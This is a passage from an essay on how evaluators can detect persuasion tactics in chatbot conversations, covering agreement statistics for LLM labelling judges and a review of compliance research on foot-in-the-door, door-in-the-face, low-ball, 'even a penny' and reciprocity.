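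Suppose two judges read 100 messages and each marks ten as guilt appeals. Five of those messages are the same for both judges, and 85 messages are marked by neither, so the judges agree on 90% of the messages. By chance they would both say "guilt" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "no guilt" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. This describes the judges better than 90% does, because when one of them marks a guilt appeal, the other marks it only half the time.

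*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* used three language models from different companies, Qwen3, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Phi-4, to label all 10,600 turns written by people trying to persuade someone to donate. Agreement between pairs of models on the individual strategies, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. All three models chose the same label in 34.1% of turns. These figures include turns with no persuasion, such as greetings and practical arrangements, which made up 44% of the total by Qwen3's count. Agreement on the persuasive turns alone may well be lower.

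An expert then checked a sample of 100 labels and confirmed 84, despite the models' low agreement with each other. The expert was reviewing labels that a model had already chosen. If a turn could reasonably count as either an emotional appeal or an empathy appeal, the expert might accept whichever label the model had given it, while two models choosing independently would disagree. Most of the 16 labels that the expert rejected were confusions between similar tactics like these. So the models' labels are mostly defensible, but often another label would be too.

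The choice of model can change a count substantially. Qwen3 labelled 104 of the 1,017 conversations as containing guilt appeals, Mistral-Small-3.2 labelled 35 and Phi-4 labelled 36. Only 16 conversations got the label from all three. An evaluator measuring how often persuaders use guilt would get about 10% with one judge and about 3.5% with another. The labels were not just noise, since conversations with guilt appeals ended in fewer donations whichever model did the labelling, but an evaluator could not use them to establish how common guilt appeals are.

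No study has measured whether people would do better with the 41 strategies. Wang and colleagues measured how well people agreed when using a simpler scheme with ten strategies. Four research assistants labelled ten conversations, discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme. They then practised twice on five more conversations and reached a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two labellers, above 0.70 in every category. After that, each of them labelled different conversations alone. People can therefore agree fairly well on a short list after training, although this evidence comes from very few conversations.

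Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues compared models with human labels directly. They had 11 annotators label 746 dialogues in Polish, and gave the same dialogues to five models. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's labels were correct) with recall (how many of the human labels the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.25 for individual techniques, which gives an F1 of 0.31. It never correctly identified 11 of the 58 techniques. Four of these are standard tactics from the compliance literature: low-ball, that's-not-all, disrupt-then-reframe and "even a penny".

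Problems with the annotation account for some of this. The annotators had no joint session to settle how to apply the definitions, and experts who checked samples of their work judged 73% to 100% of the labels correct, depending on the annotator. Each annotator also labelled techniques in only two of the nine categories, so some of the models' apparent errors are probably correct labels that no annotator had been assigned to look for.

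In other ways the test was easier than real conversations would be. The researchers had GPT-4o write some of the dialogues to illustrate particular techniques. When they had others translated into Polish, they told the model to make any manipulation much more prominent. The models they tested are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

Better models can't fix the list of tactics, however. If a message fits two definitions, a stronger model still has to pick one or report both, and it can't use a label that isn't on the list. Models trained on similar text may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

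### A tactic spread over several turns

Some tactics are hard to label for another reason, which is that no single message contains them.

Suppose the hospice replaces its doorstep volunteer with a chatbot, and a woman called Nadia visits the website. In turn 1, the chatbot asks her to sign a petition to restore the hospice's public grant, and in turn 2 she signs. In turn 3, the chatbot explains that the grant used to pay for two night nurses, and in turn 4 Nadia says that this is a pity. In turn 5, the chatbot asks whether she would give $10 and adds, "Even a small amount helps." In turn 6, she gives $10.

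The chatbot has used two tactics from the literature. A judge who reads only the fifth turn can identify the legitimizing of paltry contributions, because the whole tactic is in one sentence. Foot-in-the-door spans two turns, with a request for a signature in the first and a request for money in the fifth. A judge who reads only one of those turns, however carefully, has no reason to label it "foot-in-the-door".

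More capable judges would have the same trouble, because the fifth turn doesn't contain enough information to identify the tactic. If Nadia had declined to sign the petition, the chatbot could still have said exactly the same things, but there would have been no foot-in-the-door, because she had not granted the smaller request. If the chatbot had opened by asking for $200 and Nadia had refused, the same fifth turn would have completed a door-in-the-face. The tactic depends on what the chatbot asked for earlier and on how Nadia answered, so a judge needs both sides of the conversation.

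| What the judge reads | Can it find foot-in-the-door? | Can it find "even a small amount helps"? |
|---|---|---|
| The fifth turn alone | No | Yes |
| All of the chatbot's turns, without Nadia's | No, because it can't see that she signed | Yes |
| The whole chat, with one label allowed per turn | Yes, but the fifth turn then has no room for the other label | Yes, with the same problem |
| The whole chat, with several labels allowed | Yes | Yes |

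The models in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* labelled each turn using its text and up to five earlier turns. At the fifth turn of Nadia's chat, those earlier turns could have included the petition. But the donation conversations had about ten turns from the persuader alone, so an opening request would often have been too far back to be included when a larger one came. The models also had to give each turn a single label.

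Even with several labels allowed, annotators could not have recorded the tactic "even a small amount helps", because the list has no label for it. The paper illustrates reciprocity with a turn that includes "Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." The offer to match the donation probably justifies the reciprocity label, but the remark about small amounts is not recorded.

In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang and colleagues labelled individual sentences. They define foot-in-the-door in the usual way, with two requests, but the sentences they give as examples contain only one step. One is "Even five cents can help save children's life", and another says that a dollar a day can feed a child for a month. These are much closer to the "even a penny will help" tactic.

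Presumably the assistants, who had to label individual sentences, came to use this label for sentences that mention small amounts. Their agreement was still above 0.70, but labellers can apply a label consistently even when it has the wrong name. Anyone who used this dataset to test whether foot-in-the-door works might largely be testing a different tactic.

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues gave their models whole dialogues, so foot-in-the-door was at least visible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found two of the five cases and raised no false alarms. It found none of the nine cases of "even a penny", which should have been the easier tactic. The way the researchers organised the task probably explains this. A model first chose from the nine categories and then saw only the techniques in the categories it had chosen. "Even a penny" was under consistency, together with default settings and public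 commitments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose that category for only 8% of the dialogues that the annotators had marked with it, so in most cases it probably never saw the "even a penny" label.

There are too few cases to show which tactic is easier to detect. The results suggest that a judge given the whole conversation can find a tactic that spans several turns, and that a poorly chosen category can hide a tactic that takes only one turn.

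Even the whole conversation may not be enough to identify the tactic. If Nadia had signed the petition on Monday and received the request for money in a new chat on Friday, a judge who read only Friday's transcript would miss the connection. This matters more for chatbots that remember their users than for doorstep volunteers, who seldom come back.

### Do broader categories help?

People who favour tactic labels can reply that evaluators seldom need 41 of them. If models confuse emotional appeals with empathy appeals, an evaluator can remove that disagreement by counting both as emotional influence. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* reports agreement at three levels of detail, so readers can check how much merging labels reduces disagreement.

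| Level of detail | Kappa between pairs of models | All three models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Individual strategies | 0.38–0.54 | 34.1% of turns |
| Categories | 0.44–0.62 | 47.5% of turns |
| Persuasion or conversation management | 0.66–0.75 | Not reported |

Agreement rises at each step. Some of the rise in the last column was inevitable, because models that choose the same strategy must also agree on its category. Kappa, which corrects for the higher level of chance agreement, also rises, but only slightly between strategies and categories. With 11 categories of persuasion, the three models still disagreed on more than half of the turns. They reached good agreement only on whether a turn contained persuasion at all, which doesn't identify the tactics used.

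The models' agreement with the human labels from Wang and colleagues' assistants was no more encouraging. The researchers reduced both schemes to three classes (persuasive appeals, persuasive questions and everything else) and found a kappa of 0.507.

Muir and colleagues report a much higher figure. Two members of their team labelled 12 transcripts with the seven broad strategies, and their intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was 0.97. But this measure is designed for numerical scores, so it may only show that the two raters found each strategy about equally often, even if they marked different sentences. Muir and colleagues don't give a figure for the 42 techniques.

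In the Polish dialogues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored an average F1 of 0.45 for categories, compared with 0.31 for techniques, but its category scores varied widely. It scored 0.62 for both appeals to emotion and biased presentation of information, but only 0.17 for modifying the context and 0.14 for consistency. It scored higher than that on many individual techniques, such as 0.75 for "You will probably refuse, but…", which has a recognisable wording. A broad category seems to help when the techniques in it look similar in the text. Default settings and "even a penny" are grouped together because the researchers think both exploit a wish for consistency, but they have little else in common, and a judge can't see that wish in the text.

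The more serious objection to broad categories is that the experimental evidence is about particular tactics. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, "commitment and consistency" covers both foot-in-the-door, which requires the person to agree to the first request, and door-in-the-face, which requires her to refuse it. Experiments usually test the two separately, so an evaluator can't match a count of the category with a measured effect. An evaluator who gives up that match to get better agreement between labellers loses the main reason for borrowing labels from compliance research, and might as well write her own.

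A researcher could keep a short list of specific tactics and define each one by things a judge can observe. For "even a small amount helps", the judge would look for a sentence telling the user that a very small contribution is worthwhile. For tactics that use two requests, the judge would record each request, its size and the user's answer, and a fixed rule would then name the tactic. Judges would sometimes disagree, for example about whether a signature is a smaller favour than ten dollars, but their disagreements would be about something in the conversation.

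## Tactics that use two requests: foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face and low-ball

A rule for identifying tactics from a record of requests and answers needs exact definitions. Experimenters have supplied them for foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face and low-ball. In all three, the requester first asks for something else or offers better terms, then makes the target request, which is what they actually want.

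### Foot-in-the-door

In the foot-in-the-door tactic, the requester asks for something so small that nearly everyone agrees, lets the person do it, and later makes the larger target request. Freedman and Fraser tested this by telephone, comparing four groups of housewives in California. The target request was to let several men into the woman's home to list all her household products.

| What happened a few days earlier | Agreed to the visit |
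|---|---|
| She answered a few questions about the soap she used | 53% |
| She agreed to answer questions, but the caller put them off until later | 33% |
| The caller told her about his organisation and asked for nothing | 28% |
| No call | 22% |

Neither hearing about the organisation beforehand nor agreeing to an interview that never took place made much difference to whether women let the men in. Doing the small favour seems to matter more than promising it, although groups of only 36 women are too small to distinguish 33% from 28% or 22%.

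In their other experiment, a researcher asked householders to put up a large road-safety billboard in the front yard. Of those with no earlier contact, 17% agreed. Two weeks earlier, a different researcher had asked the other householders for a small favour, which was to display a small sign or sign a petition about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Of those asked to display a safe-driving sign, 76% later agreed to the billboard, compared with 47% or 48% in each of the other three groups.

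So asking people to sign a petition about scenery nearly tripled agreement to a billboard about driving. The two researchers also acted as if they were unconnected, so people probably did not agree to the billboard to please someone they had already helped.

### Self-perception and its rivals

Freedman and Fraser suspected that doing a small favour changes how people see themselves. Other psychologists linked this idea to self-perception theory, which holds that people infer what they are like partly from what they have done. On this account, a householder who signs a hospice's petition notices that nobody forced her and concludes that she is someone who supports good causes. A week later, she gives $10 because doing so fits how she now sees herself.

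The theory predicts that the effect will survive a delay and a change of requester, because the householder will still see herself the same way. Paying her to sign should weaken the effect, since she can then attribute her signature to the money. A more demanding first favour should strengthen it, because an hour's work is better evidence of generosity than a signature. If she refuses the first request, she should become less likely to help later.

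Snyder and Cunningham tested the prediction about refusal in *To comply or not comply* (1975). They asked 30 people to answer eight questions by telephone, which almost anyone would do, and 32 others to answer 50, which almost nobody would. They then asked both groups to answer 30 questions for a different organisation. People first asked to answer eight questions agreed more often than people who heard only the 30-question request, and people first asked to answer 50 agreed less often.

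Other evidence is less favourable to self-perception theory. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon pooled the experiments on foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984). As the theory predicts, the delay between requests made no difference to foot-in-the-door, while offering an incentive for the small favour changed the effect. But more demanding first favours did not produce larger effects. They concluded that both this theory and the usual theory of door-in-the-face were "flawed seriously".

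A later field experiment, *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, varied both the size of the first request and whether people carried it out or only agreed to it. The results were consistent with people inferring something about themselves, but not with the strict version of the theory. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) found the usual effect among students with a clear idea of who they were. These students were more likely to help with a food drive if they had signed a letter about aid for the homeless a few days earlier. Someone with a vaguer self-image may not conclude much about themselves from signing a letter.

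One rival explanation is that people want to act consistently with what they have already done, whether or not their view of themselves has changed. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) group foot-in-the-door and low-ball on this basis, describing both as small preparatory acts that make people more likely to accept a demanding request. Another explanation is that people judge a request by whatever information comes to mind most easily, and an earlier request changes which information that is. Tybout, Sternthal and Calder (1983) supported this account with four experiments in *Information availability as a determinant of multiple request effectiveness*. It could explain why the same procedure sometimes increases compliance, sometimes has no effect and sometimes reduces it.

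The psychologist Jerry Burger argued in a 1999 review that several processes operate at once, some pushing people towards agreeing and others towards refusing. This is probably right, but it means that an evaluator who knows only that a chatbot asked for a small thing and then a large one can't predict which processes will have the stronger effect.

### When foot-in-the-door backfires

Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied whether the larger request came at once or two days later, and whether it came from the same person or someone else. When the same person made the larger request immediately, 7% agreed, compared with 27% of a control group that received only the larger request. In every other condition, agreement was higher than in the control group.

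Someone who has just done a favour for a caller may feel taken advantage of if the caller immediately asks for a bigger one. Psychologists call the urge to resist such pressure reactance. The connection between the two requests is less obvious when the second comes two days later or from a different caller.

The 1984 meta-analysis found no relation between delay and effect, which seems to contradict this. But the delay may matter mainly when the same person asks twice, and that pattern could easily be lost in an average over all the experiments. This case matters more to evaluators than the average does, because a chatbot that makes two requests in one conversation is the same requester asking again after a few minutes. If people react to a chatbot as they did to Chartrand and colleagues' caller, Nadia's petition would make her less likely to give the hospice $10.

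Estimates of the average effect are modest. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues reported a weak effect overall, and nearly half of the studies they reviewed found no effect or the opposite effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* put foot-in-the-door at r = .17, even under optimal conditions. If about half of people agree, that is a gap of 17 percentage points. The effects in the founding study were much larger, with an r of about .32 for the soap experiment and about .59 for the small sign about safe driving, so anyone who knows only that study will greatly overestimate the tactic.

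Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon also concluded that both tactics need a prosocial topic, such as a charity or a public campaign. A chatbot that asks for an email address and then tries to sell a subscription is using foot-in-the-door by definition, but the average effect is weak evidence of whether the tactic will work.

### Door-in-the-face

In the door-in-the-face tactic, the requester asks for something almost anyone would refuse and, after the refusal, asks for something smaller. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) asked students on a university campus to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week, for at least two years. After the students refused, the requester asked if they would instead take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Of these students, 50.0% agreed, compared with 16.7%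 of students who were asked only about the zoo trip.

Each of the three experiments in the paper included another group, which tested a different explanation.

| Large request refused, then the zoo trip | Zoo trip alone | Additional group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 25% when the requester described both jobs and asked for either one |
| 56% | 32% | 11% when a different person asked about the zoo |
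| 54% | 33% | 33% when the opening request was for a similar trip to a museum |

Cialdini and colleagues attributed the effect to reciprocal concessions. When a requester reduces the request from two years to two hours, he seems to have given something up, and the other person feels that she should concede something too, by agreeing. This explains why the effect disappears when a different person makes the second request, since that person has conceded nothing. It also explains why asking first for the museum trip did not help, because the zoo trip was no smaller a favour.

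A simpler explanation is perceptual contrast. Two hours sounds short after two years, just as a warm room feels cool after a sauna. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) tried to separate the two explanations, using an example from the comic strip *Blondie*. Blondie asks her husband, Dagwood, if she can keep a new hat, dress and shoes. When he refuses, she asks to keep only the hat, which is what she wanted all along. The hat is cheaper than the whole outfit, and Blondie also appears to have made a sacrifice, so we can't tell from Dagwood's answer alone which of these persuaded him.

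The campus experiments are evidence against contrast as the main cause. If contrast were enough, hearing about the two-year job should have raised agreement almost as much as refusing it did, and it shouldn't have mattered who asked about the zoo. The groups had only about 20 to 24 students each, but the drop from 56% to 11% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Guilt may also explain why door-in-the-face works. Someone who turns down a good cause may feel bad, and agreeing to a smaller request is a quick way to feel better. This fits the 1984 meta-analysis, which found that the tactic works only for prosocial requests and only when the delay between requests is brief, since guilt about refusing a charity presumably fades. Guilt explains less well why changing the requester mattered, since a guilty student could have made amends by helping anyone take the group to the zoo.

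Social responsibility theory offers a related explanation that doesn't involve guilt. According to the theory, people hold themselves to a standard of helping those in need, and refusing the first request makes them think about that standard just before they hear a request they can manage. In 2000, Tusing and Dillard found that people tend to see door-in-the-face as a request for help rather than as bargaining. This is some evidence against the reciprocal concessions explanation, which treats the exchange as a kind of negotiation.

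If the smaller request in door-in-the-face works as a concession, larger concessions should work better. A 1986 meta-analysis by Fern, Monroe and Avila did not find this, but Feeley, Fico and colleagues did in *Is the Door-in-the-Face a Concession?* (2017). In 25 comparisons where they could calculate how much the requester had come down, the size of the concession correlated at 0.35 with the size of the effect. Where they could not calculate it, they asked undergraduates to rate the concessions, and the correlations were 0.55 over 12 comparisons and 0.68 over nine more.

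Feeley and colleagues take this as support for reciprocal concessions. The support is rather weak, because there are few comparisons and the rival theories can predict the same pattern. If the smaller request stays the same, a larger concession means a more extreme opening request, which also creates a stronger contrast. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that further analyses in a successful 2021 replication also favoured reciprocity. On balance, reciprocal concessions explain the original experiments best, but probably not the whole effect.

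Door-in-the-face can also backfire. Marlone Henderson and colleagues tested it on 710 people, some of whom they had prompted to think abstractly by asking about their broad goals in life. UT Austin News' *Popular ‘Door-in-the-Face’ Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* reports that abstract thinkers who had just refused an extreme request were less likely than concrete thinkers to agree to a small one. In a preliminary experiment, abstract thinkers had also rated themselves as more selfish after refusing to organise a blood drive. The researchers think such people treat one refusal as evidence about their whole character. The self-perception account of foot-in-the-door is similar, except that people draw conclusions about themselves from agreeing to a request. Even for concrete thinkers, door-in-the-face worked only as well as making the small request outright.

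### Saying yes and doing it

Door-in-the-face has a larger effect on what people promise than on what they do. A 2012 meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley's group found effects of r = .126 on verbal compliance (78 comparisons) and r = .052 on behavioural compliance (39 comparisons), the latter not statistically significant. Feeley's *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) has more data and gives the best current estimates, which are r = .14 for verbal compliance (89 comparisons) and r = .08 for behavioural compliance (53 comparisons). Both are significant, and the behavioural effects have grown over the years. These effects are about as large as those of foot-in-the-door. In 2005, Pascual and Guéguen examined studies that tested both tactics and found no reliable difference between them.

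Suppose the hospice wants volunteers for an evening shift. If about half of people say yes on average, an r of .14 means that door-in-the-face brings in 14 more promises for every hundred people asked. If about a quarter of people actually turn up, an r of .08 means about seven more volunteers per hundred asked. The gain in volunteers is about half the gain in promises, though this is only an illustration because the two averages come from different sets of comparisons.

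One likely reason is that a person who feels uncomfortable about refusing twice can end the discomfort by saying yes, and the requester is no longer there by the evening of the shift. Differences between kinds of request fit this explanation. In the 2012 meta-analysis, door-in-the-face raised verbal agreement more for volunteering and taking part in research than for other requests, such as donations. In the 2025 review, it raised behavioural compliance more for money than for volunteering. People can promise their time and later not give it, whereas someone who agrees to donate often has to pay immediately.

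A transcript that ends with "OK, sign me up" records only verbal compliance, which is all a simulated user can provide. An evaluator who compares tactics by how often users say yes will probably overrate those that work by making refusal awkward. She may also overestimate the harm, since a user who promises to move their savings and then forgets has lost nothing.

The gap between agreeing and acting may be smaller when a user can act without leaving the chat. With a payment button under the message, she can pay seconds after agreeing, which leaves her little time to change her mind. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the same share of promises is always kept. An evaluator who wants to know what people do has to track whether they pay, sign or turn up.

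The 2025 review also found that door-in-the-face raised verbal compliance more when participants were students and when fewer people would have agreed to the request on its own. The founding study used students, and only 17% of its control group agreed, which may help explain why its effect was so much larger than the average.

### Low-ball

The low-ball tactic involves only one favour. The requester gets agreement on attractive terms, reveals an added burden before the person has carried out her side, and asks if she still agrees. Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, give the example of a car salesman who agrees a price and then "discovers" that the real price is $500 higher.

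Cialdini, Cacioppo, Bassett and Miller published the founding study of the low-ball tactic in 1978. They telephoned students to ask them to take part in a psychology experiment that started at seven in the morning. Some students learned the time at the outset, and 24% of them turned up. Others agreed before they learned the time, and 53% of them turned up. These figures count people who did what they had promised, unlike the figures for the household visit or the zoo trip.

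Burger and Caputo found 19 published comparisons of the low-ball with a plain request. Pooling all participants, they report that 53.7% complied after a low-ball and 32.6% after a plain request (r = .21, odds ratio = 2.41). The individual results in their table give totals of 52.6% and 31.8%, but the discrepancy with the reported figures is too small to matter.

A more serious problem is that simple addition mixes people from studies with very different requests. In one experiment, researchers asked smokers to go without tobacco, and 75% complied after a low-ball, compared with 4% without it. In another, about buying a product, 5% complied after a low-ball, compared with 20% without it. The Mantel–Haenszel method avoids this problem by comparing each low-ball group only with its own control group. It gives an odds ratio of about 2.8 for the same data, so simple addition does not explain the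 effect. Publication bias might explain some of it, because Burger and Caputo searched only for articles in English-language journals, and researchers whose low-ball failed may never have published their results.

Psychologists have suggested three reasons why the tactic works:

- **Commitment to the action.** A student who has agreed to take part in an experiment has made a decision, and sticks to it when the cost rises.
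- **Commitment to the requester.** She has promised to help a particular person and hasn't yet done so.
- **Self-presentation.** She doesn't want to look insincere or mean by backing out.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour any of the three explanations. Burger and Petty found in 1981 that the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person revealed the less attractive terms, which suggests that the promise to the requester matters. Burger and Cornelius found in 2003 that people whom the requester interrupted before they could answer the original offer later complied less often than people who had said yes aloud. This fits a concern about appearances, but saying yes aloud could also strengthen either kind of commitment. The tactic also seems to need a free choice at the start, which is compatible with all three. Burger and Caputo think that all three probably contribute.

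### How far the price can rise

A small increase seems to work better than a large one. In a 1989 study, Wang, Brownstein and Katzev simply asked some people for $2 for the American Cancer Society. They asked others for a smaller amount and, once those people agreed, asked for the rest of the $2 for a special cancer programme.

| Opening request | Total requested | Gave the full $2 |
|---|---|---|
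| $2.00 | $2.00 | 26.3% |
| $1.50 | $2.00 | 40.5% |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | $2.00 | 10.8% |

Burger and Caputo then pooled the studies in which the cost rose by at least half. After a low-ball, 27.6% of people complied, compared with 35.5% after a plain request. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it gives no sign that the tactic helped. They report an odds ratio of 1.29, which would suggest that it did, but this figure is the control group's percentage divided by the low-ball group's. The actual odds ratio, comparing low-ball with control, is about 0.69.

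The evidence is thin, however, with only five comparisons behind the result for large increases and two behind the result for small ones. One of the five had the opposite result: 53% of people agreed to answer 75 maths questions after first agreeing to 25, compared with 37% who heard about all 75 at once. Wang and colleagues' procedure is also a doubtful case of low-ball. Someone who agrees to give 50 cents and is then asked for another $1.50 has arguably received two requests, a small one and a larger one, from the same person with no delay. That is the form of foot-in-the-door that backfired for Chartrand and colleagues.

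Still, a limit on price rises makes sense. People may use the original price as an anchor, a reference point for judging the new one, and a big jump makes the new price look unreasonable. They may also notice that somebody is trying to trick them. If the hospice volunteer gets agreement to $10 and then explains that he meant $10 a month, the yearly cost rises to $120, and he shouldn't count on the published average.

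A hotel chatbot that quotes €100 and adds a €9 cleaning fee after the user agrees is much closer to the successful experiments. Under the judgement view, it is also a stronger case of manipulation than most uses of foot-in-the-door. If the chatbot had information about the fee when it quoted the price, it left out a fact the user needed to decide, whereas asking for a signature before asking for a donation doesn't have to hide anything.

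### What a transcript must contain

The table shows the sequence of requests and answers for each tactic. The experiments suggest that the conditions in the last column affect whether the tactic works, but those conditions don't determine whether it is present.

| Tactic | Sequence that must appear | Conditions to record |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | A small request, the user's agreement, then a larger request | Whether she carried out the small request, any reward for it, the delay, and who asked each time |
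| Door-in-the-face | A large request, the user's refusal, then a smaller request | The delay, who asked each time, how far the request came down, and whether it is for a good cause |
| Low-ball | An offer, the user's agreement, then worse terms for the same thing before she has received or done it | The size of the increase, who revealed it, and whether she was free to refuse the original offer |

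Some answers are hard to classify, such as when a chatbot asks Nadia for $200 and she says "maybe later". The judge needs a rule for whether that counts as a refusal, and should apply it to every conversation.

It also matters who first raises the idea of a smaller request. Suppose Nadia turns down $200 and asks, "Is there anything smaller I could do?" If the chatbot then suggests $10, the amounts follow the same sequence as in door-in-the-face, but the chatbot is answering her question. A judge who records only the amounts and her answers would wrongly label this door-in-the-face. The simplest fix is to apply that label only when the requester makes the smaller request without being asked for one.

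For low-ball, the transcript can show that the price went up after the user agreed, but often not why. The hotel might have changed its rates mid-conversation, or the chatbot might have withheld a fee it had information about from the start. A developer can usually find out, because the system's logs show what price information the chatbot had when it made the original offer.

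## Tactics that use one request: small contributions, favours and reminders of freedom

The remaining tactics involve only one request. The requester adds a phrase to it, changes how it sounds, or does something for the person beforehand.

For scale, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022) combined many meta-analyses and found that the average intervention to raise giving had an effect of r = .08, or about 8 percentage points if half of people give. The average was .15 for whether people gave and .06 for how much they gave, although the difference was not statistically significant. Most figures for single-request tactics measure whether people agree, so .15 is the fairer comparison. Saeri and colleagues have little confidence in the exact averages, partly because many of the reviews they used did not address publication bias.

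On the judgement view, it also matters whether a tactic gives someone a reason to agree or bypasses their reasoning. Several of these tactics seem to do both to some extent.

### "Even a penny will help"

In 1976, Cialdini and Schroeder tested the legitimizing of paltry contributions by sending collectors door to door in a suburb for the American Cancer Society. When the collectors simply asked for a donation, 28.6% of people gave. When they added "even a penny will help", 50% gave. Donors gave about the same amount on average in both groups, so adding the phrase raised considerably more money.

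The founding experiment's effect on agreement works out to about r = .22, close to the highest of the later averages. Founding experiments can be a poor guide to a tactic, as Freedman and Fraser's was for foot-in-the-door. There are three meta-analyses. The first, by Andrews and colleagues (2008), covered 19 studies with 2,730 people and found r = .11 overall, and r = .18 (an odds ratio of 2.41) after leaving out requests by post and studies that counted pledges. The second is *A meta-analytic review of the legitimization of paltry favors compliance strategy*, and the third is Bolkan and Rains's (2017) *The Legitimization of Paltry Contributions as a Compliance-Gaining Technique*.

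The table gives their results as correlations. The figures marked "about" are conversions from another measure, the difference between groups in standard deviations.

| Meta-analysis | Agreeing to give | Mean gift per donor | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | .11 (.18 for immediate, in-person gifts) | Not pooled | Not pooled |
| *A meta-analytic review of the legitimization of paltry favors compliance strategy* | about .09 | about −.07 | about .07 |
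| Bolkan and Rains | .22 | −.23 | .03 |

All three find that the phrase gets more people to give, but the two newer ones seem to disagree about the amounts given. *A meta-analytic review of the legitimization of paltry favors compliance strategy* concludes that the phrase raises more in total without markedly reducing the average gift, while Bolkan and Rains conclude that gifts get smaller and totals stay similar. But .03 and .07 are both small and close together, so they disagree about the total mostly over whether a small gain is real.

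Saeri and colleagues describe the total benefit as negligible, relying on Bolkan and Rains as the largest of the three reviews. That review has the most comparisons (34 for agreement), but according to Saeri and colleagues' own table, the 2016 review had about twice as many participants (6,400 against 3,181). There is no strong reason to prefer one to the other.

### More donors and smaller gifts

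The total raised is the number of people asked, times the share who give, times the mean gift. Suppose collectors ask 1,000 people, and the phrase raises the number of donors from 286 to 500, the same rates as in the 1976 experiment. The total then stays the same if the mean gift falls by about 43%, to 286/500 of what it was. The table shows this with an invented mean gift of $5.

| Request | Donors per 1,000 asked | Mean gift | Total |
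|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 286 | $5.00 | $1,430 |
| With the phrase, mean gift unchanged | 500 | $5.00 | $2,500 |
| With the phrase, mean gift down 20% | 500 | $4.00 | $2,000 |
| With the phrase, mean gift down 43% | 500 | $2.86 | $1,430 |
| With the phrase, mean gift down 60% | 500 | $2.00 | $1,000 |

The mean gift can fall even if nobody gives less. Suppose the original 286 donors still give $5 each, and the phrase brings in 214 new donors who give $1 each. The mean falls by 34%, to $3.29, but the charity receives an extra $214. Comparing mean gifts involves two different sets of donors, because the phrase affects who donates. The total avoids this problem because it covers everyone the collectors asked, including those who gave nothing.

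The tactic increases the number of donors but may have almost no effect on the amount of money raised, so whether it "works" depends on which outcome a researcher measures. A charity might reasonably care about either, because a person who gives a dollar this year may give more next year.

The same choice affects tests of chatbots. If a chatbot tells users that even a small amount helps, more of them might pay while the total stays the same. An evaluator who records only the average payment per user would then miss the chatbot's influence on users who would otherwise have refused. It would be better to record how many users pay and how much each one pays.

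### Image and need

One explanation is that the tactic makes refusing look bad. A householder who refuses even a penny can't easily claim that she can't afford to give, so she may look mean to the collector or to herself. If she does give, she will usually give more than a penny, because a single penny would also look mean. This would explain why some studies find no fall in the average gift.

Another explanation is that the phrase makes the charity sound desperate. To try to distinguish the two, Cialdini and Schroeder had some collectors say that they had already received contributions "from a penny on up", which makes a small gift acceptable without suggesting that the charity is short of money. This wording worked about as well as the original phrase, which favours the first explanation.

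Bolkan and Rains tested three explanations across the published studies and found support for both concern about image and perceived need. Saeri and colleagues summarise the results as showing a weaker effect when people felt they had no time or no wish to give, or found the request inconvenient. That makes sense, because the phrase addresses only the excuse about money. However, *A meta-analytic review of the legitimization of paltry favors compliance strategy* tested 14 variables and found that none explained differences in how many people agreed. Comparing studies after the fact is a weak way to test a psychological explanation, since studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others.

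If people give to protect their image, the tactic should work best when somebody is waiting for an answer. Reeves, Macolini and Martin, in *Legitimizing Paltry Contributions*, compared requests for money on the spot with requests to post it later. The tactic increased immediate donations, but virtually nobody posted anything. The researchers see this as some support for the image explanation. The result for posted gifts is hard to interpret, though, because a tactic has little chance to show an effect when almost nobody gives.

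In an experiment in bakeries, however, researchers put an opaque collection box by the till with a written appeal, and customers donated more when the sign added that even a one-centime coin would help. Nobody asked them for money directly, so the phrase evidently doesn't need a collector to say it in person, though customers may still have wanted to look generous to themselves or to the baker. This is relevant to chatbots, which also make their appeals in writing.

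The phrase gives some people a real reason to donate. Someone with only two dollars to spare may assume that such a small gift is useless or even insulting, and learning otherwise helps her decide. For someone who had decided not to give, the phrase mainly removes a polite way of refusing. It can also mislead if the charity spends more on processing a penny than the penny is worth. A judge can't tell from the phrase alone which of these applies.

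### A favour before the request

Dennis Regan tested the reciprocity tactic in 1971 by pairing each student with a man who was secretly working for him. In one group, the man returned from a break with a soft drink for the student as well as himself. He later asked the student to buy raffle tickets. Students who had received a drink bought about twice as many as those who had received nothing.

People may return a favour because of what others will think of them or because of what they will think of themselves. Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) tried to separate these motives in *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, a study of 166 students, some of whom received a small favour before a request. According to Cialdini and Goldstein, Whatley and colleagues proposed that people comply in public to avoid shame and fear, and in private to relieve guilt and pity. If so,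 a user might feel obliged to repay a chatbot even if nobody would know whether she did.

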